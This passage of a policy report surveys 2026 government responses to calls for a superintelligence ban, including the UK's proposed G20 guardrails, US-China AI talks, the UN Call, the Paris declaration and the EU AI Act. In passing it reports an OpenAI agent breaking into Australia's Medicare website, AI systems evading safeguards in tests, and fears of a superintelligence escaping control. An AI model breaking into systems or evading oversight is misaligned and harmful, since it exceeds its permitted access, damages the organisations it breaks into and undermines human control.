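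Some of the evidence behind the warning concerns hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the hacking tasks AI can complete alone were doubling in length every eight months, and that by February 2026 they were doubling in less than five. At the slower rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the faster rate, more than five times as long. These figures support the claim that AI is improving quickly, but are only indirect evidence that it can improve itself.

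Burnham also told the MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the previous week, which forced some services offline. Investigators inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature, and had not yet identified the attackers. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI.

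A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped the DWP attack, because the attackers evidently used tools that already existed. The government's domestic response therefore focused mostly on cybersecurity. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against AI-powered attacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham promised to pass the cybersecurity bill to which Sobel had tried to add shutdown powers. The one amendment he announced would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

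### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

The evening after Burnham gave evidence, the government published his two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). In it, he proposes one international principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and four guardrails that he wants other governments to agree on, none of which bans a class of system.

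| Burnham's guardrail | The campaigns' nearest demand | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | ControlAI's UK bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence and let ministers halt dangerous work for up to six months | Build a superintelligence that it claims it can control |
| Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents | MIRI's draft would require approval before training above 10²² FLOP | Train a model of any size after disclosing the risks |
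| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | PauseAI wants an international agency with power to refuse training runs and deployments | Continue after a critical report, unless governments give the experts power to stop it |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | ControlAI's UK bill would make developers take precautions against hacking and weapons skills | Build more capable general-purpose models |

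The first guardrail could help the campaigns. Miotti defines superintelligence partly as something that no human can control, so a law that strictly enforced Burnham's principle would prohibit it. But Burnham has not proposed a penalty or specified who would decide whether people still had control. Without an independent judge, a developer could satisfy the principle by promising to switch off a system that misbehaved. The campaigns argue that such promises would fail with a superintelligence.

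The fourth guardrail could affect open-weight models, because a developer can't keep bad actors from getting a model once its weights are published. Read strictly, it would restrict the publication of any dangerous model, which MIRI's draft does not do. Some commentators instead want Britain to make use of open-weight models. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of the online magazine UnHerd, who thinks Britain could catch up with the United States and China by building on them and greatly expanding its data centres.

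The third guardrail depends on companies granting access. Burnham has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but they can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with a new model earlier in the year. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A year earlier, Sobel had suggested in LabourList that AISI be the regulator enforcing a ban on superintelligence.

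Burnham wants the G20 to adopt his guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host in November 2027, but he admits that the world can't wait that long. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the preceding G20 summit, in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Britain is opening AISI's expertise to other countries. The plan doesn't require companies to do anything in the meantime. ControlAI's bill would have required ministers to hold a meeting on superintelligence every six months and report their progress to Parliament.

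The choice of forum also limits what the compact can achieve. G20 leaders adopt texts by consensus, those texts create no legal duties, and Donald Trump will still be president in November 2027. In September, Britain and the other G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new AI regulators. A compact could follow that advice by having existing agencies do the checking, but an international inspectorate of the kind MIRI and PauseAI want would contradict it.

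Britain has unusual expertise to offer. The American equivalent of Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). A Guardian journalist quoted by The Week compared Burnham's ambition to Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan had some success, since Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but by then both superpowers wanted some limit on testing.

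### Trump's refusal at the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change. Revell's (2026) *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* reports that he also promised America would win the race.

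In the same speech Trump announced that his government would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because the name "sounds much better" and is "much more accurate". The official American term therefore covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The campaigns use almost the same word for what they want to ban, so American officials may now take a call to prohibit superintelligence as a call to prohibit AI. Everyone else may mistake an American announcement of talks on super intelligence for a response to the campaigns.

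Trump's government restricts AI when it sees a national interest in it. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before late July, the government had restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Washington can evidently take a powerful model out of use quickly, but Trump objects to other countries having a say in when it does so.

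### Talks between the United States and China

Three days after his speech, Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments described the agreement differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
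| Purpose | To guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Start | A new dialogue established at Trump's direction | A first round held during trade talks shortly before the summit, with another due in November |

The American name for the technology comes from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the Chinese description comes from *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin by the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson on the earlier round, held under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

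The disagreement about benefits probably matters more than the one about names. China wants fewer American restrictions on chips, and talks about the benefits of AI give it a reason to raise the issue. The American government wants to discuss safety while keeping its lead. Discussing AI in a trade setting also puts it alongside tariffs, farm exports and rare earths, so either side can trade a concession on safety for something else or suspend the talks during an unrelated dispute. Arms control negotiations usually have their own delegations for this reason.

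Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In MIRI's six-stage scenario, sharing test methods is part of the second stage, when the countries exchange information but set no limits.

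Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the summit that America opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump did acknowledge some dangers, describing AI as almost entirely positive but in need of care. The two governments had not yet settled how the incident channel would work.

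On his return, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The scope is unclear because he spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which reported no major breakthrough. The agreement on military decisions extends the understanding about nuclear weapons that Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024. It restricts how armies use AI but does not affect what companies build.

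Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent argued that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was its technological lead, which MIRI's plan would give up.

The incident channel could still be useful if both governments hear about incidents in time, but Australia's experience suggests they may not. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a department's generic address, according to Global News. Washington and Beijing can warn each other only about incidents that their own companies have detected and reported.

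Trump and Xi expected to meet again in 2026, at the Miami summit. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two sides will therefore soon bargain again over tariffs and chips, which could disrupt the AI talks.

### Declarations at the United Nations and in Paris

The UN itself has so far produced only speeches and a proposal. The day before Trump spoke, Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It proposes mandatory testing and suggests that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

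MIRI and PauseAI want, among other things, an institution that could verify compliance, so the Call is probably the closest a group of governments has come to their plans. But under the Call, governments would meet only when a threshold was crossed, and then decide what to do. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that reached the limit would already have broken the agreement. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

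The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and urged the United States and China to talk as the superpowers had during the Cold War. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. Altman said that AI could bring either a renaissance or an upheaval like the Industrial Revolution, and Amodei warned that it could endanger humanity if managed badly. The briefing did not commit the council to any action. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them, and Trump had rejected international control the day before the briefing.

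The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Statement on Superintelligence, welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, along with four civil society organisations. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository for test methods. Developers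 would follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation.

These promises are more specific than the Call's, and the companies made them too. However, the declaration begins by affirming a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence" and sets no limit on how advanced the AI may be, so companies whose stated goal is superintelligence could sign it without changing their plans.

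The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have moved even further from a ban. At the first, at Bletchley Park, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This voluntary promise is still the closest the summits have come to a conditional halt. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025.

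More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It calls for secure and trustworthy AI but is mainly about spreading AI's benefits through wider access to computing power, training, and AI for science and public services. Its safety work consists of voluntary cooperation, such as sharing tools and benchmarks. It does not commit its signatories to limiting any AI system, which helps explain why so many could sign.

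### Whether the EU AI Act reaches superintelligence

The European Union has the only binding law among these responses. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but does not ban any level of ability. A superintelligence would fall under the rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would stop training at the same figure.

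Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. These duties also apply to open-weight models in this class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

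The act therefore applies to a superintelligence that someone wants to sell in Europe. It would probably not cover a company that built one in California and used it only there, since most of the duties depend on putting the model on the EU market. The act also largely exempts research and development before that point, although a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. Campaigners fear that a superintelligence could escape control during training or internal use, before anyone tries to sell it, and withdrawing it from the European market would not help then.

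Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call in September, so the EU seems willing to go further on testing, but it has not proposed a prohibition.

### What moved the governments

Campaigners have some reason to claim that they influenced Britain's choice of forum. Sobel and the 70 MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September had already asked for action through the G20. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, wrote to Burnham the same week to ask for a new multinational treaty on AI and for AI to be put on the G7 and G20 agendas, according to a report carried by Gaydio. Burnham later put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. But any British prime minister worried about AI would have thought of the G20 in the year before hosting it, and Burnham did not adopt the prohibition that the 70 signatories wanted.

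Jones's letter cited the warning by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, so even this request owed something to a company insider.

Official advice and the DWP attack explain Burnham's change of mind better. He quoted the AISI letter at length, and his office says he had questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and credited that minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising his colleagues' understanding. Ough concluded that it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

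Parliament had heard similar advice in January, when a peer quoted an AISI warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and another from the head of MI5, in a Lords exchange on superintelligence recorded by Westminster Brief. Ministers replied that existing regulators would deal with AI. Between January and November, AISI's evidence became stronger and AI agents broke into real organisations. After the Hugging Face attack, a parliamentary committee asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient.

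The leaders who signed the Call cited incidents in which AI systems had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real-world systems, as well as warnings from scientists and technology executives. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a task force because of the Medicare breach.

Miotti credits Canada's parliamentary hearings to ControlAI's work. The Canadian government signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, but nothing published connects those signatures to the hearings. No campaign has a documented role in the US–China dialogue. MIRI has talked to members of Congress about its draft, but Bessent and Chinese trade officials arranged the talks.

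ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office before November, which may have made staff there quicker to see the attack and the AISI letter as signs of a larger danger. That would be a real achievement, but nobody in the government has said the briefing had this effect.

### Where each government stands

| Government | Stated position on a ban | Nearest step it has taken |
|---|---|---|
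| United Kingdom | Refused to back a national ban; neither accepted nor rejected an international moratorium when peers asked in January | Proposed four guardrails for a G20 compact in November 2027 |
| United States | Rejects any international control of AI | Agreed to a dialogue and incident channel with China; signed a voluntary accord with AI companies |
| China | Has not proposed one; wants AI to remain under human control | Agreed to the same dialogue and channel |
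| European Union | Has not proposed one | Requires testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models on its market |
| France | Has not proposed one | Signed the Paris declaration on common evaluation |
| Finland and Norway | Have not proposed one | Launched the Call for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution |
| Canada and the Netherlands | Have not proposed one | Signed both the Call and the Paris declaration |
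| Australia | Has not proposed one | Signed the Call; set up a task force on AI-related cyber incidents |
| Germany | Has not proposed one | Signed the Call |
| India | Has not proposed one | Hosted the New Delhi summit and endorsed its voluntary declaration |
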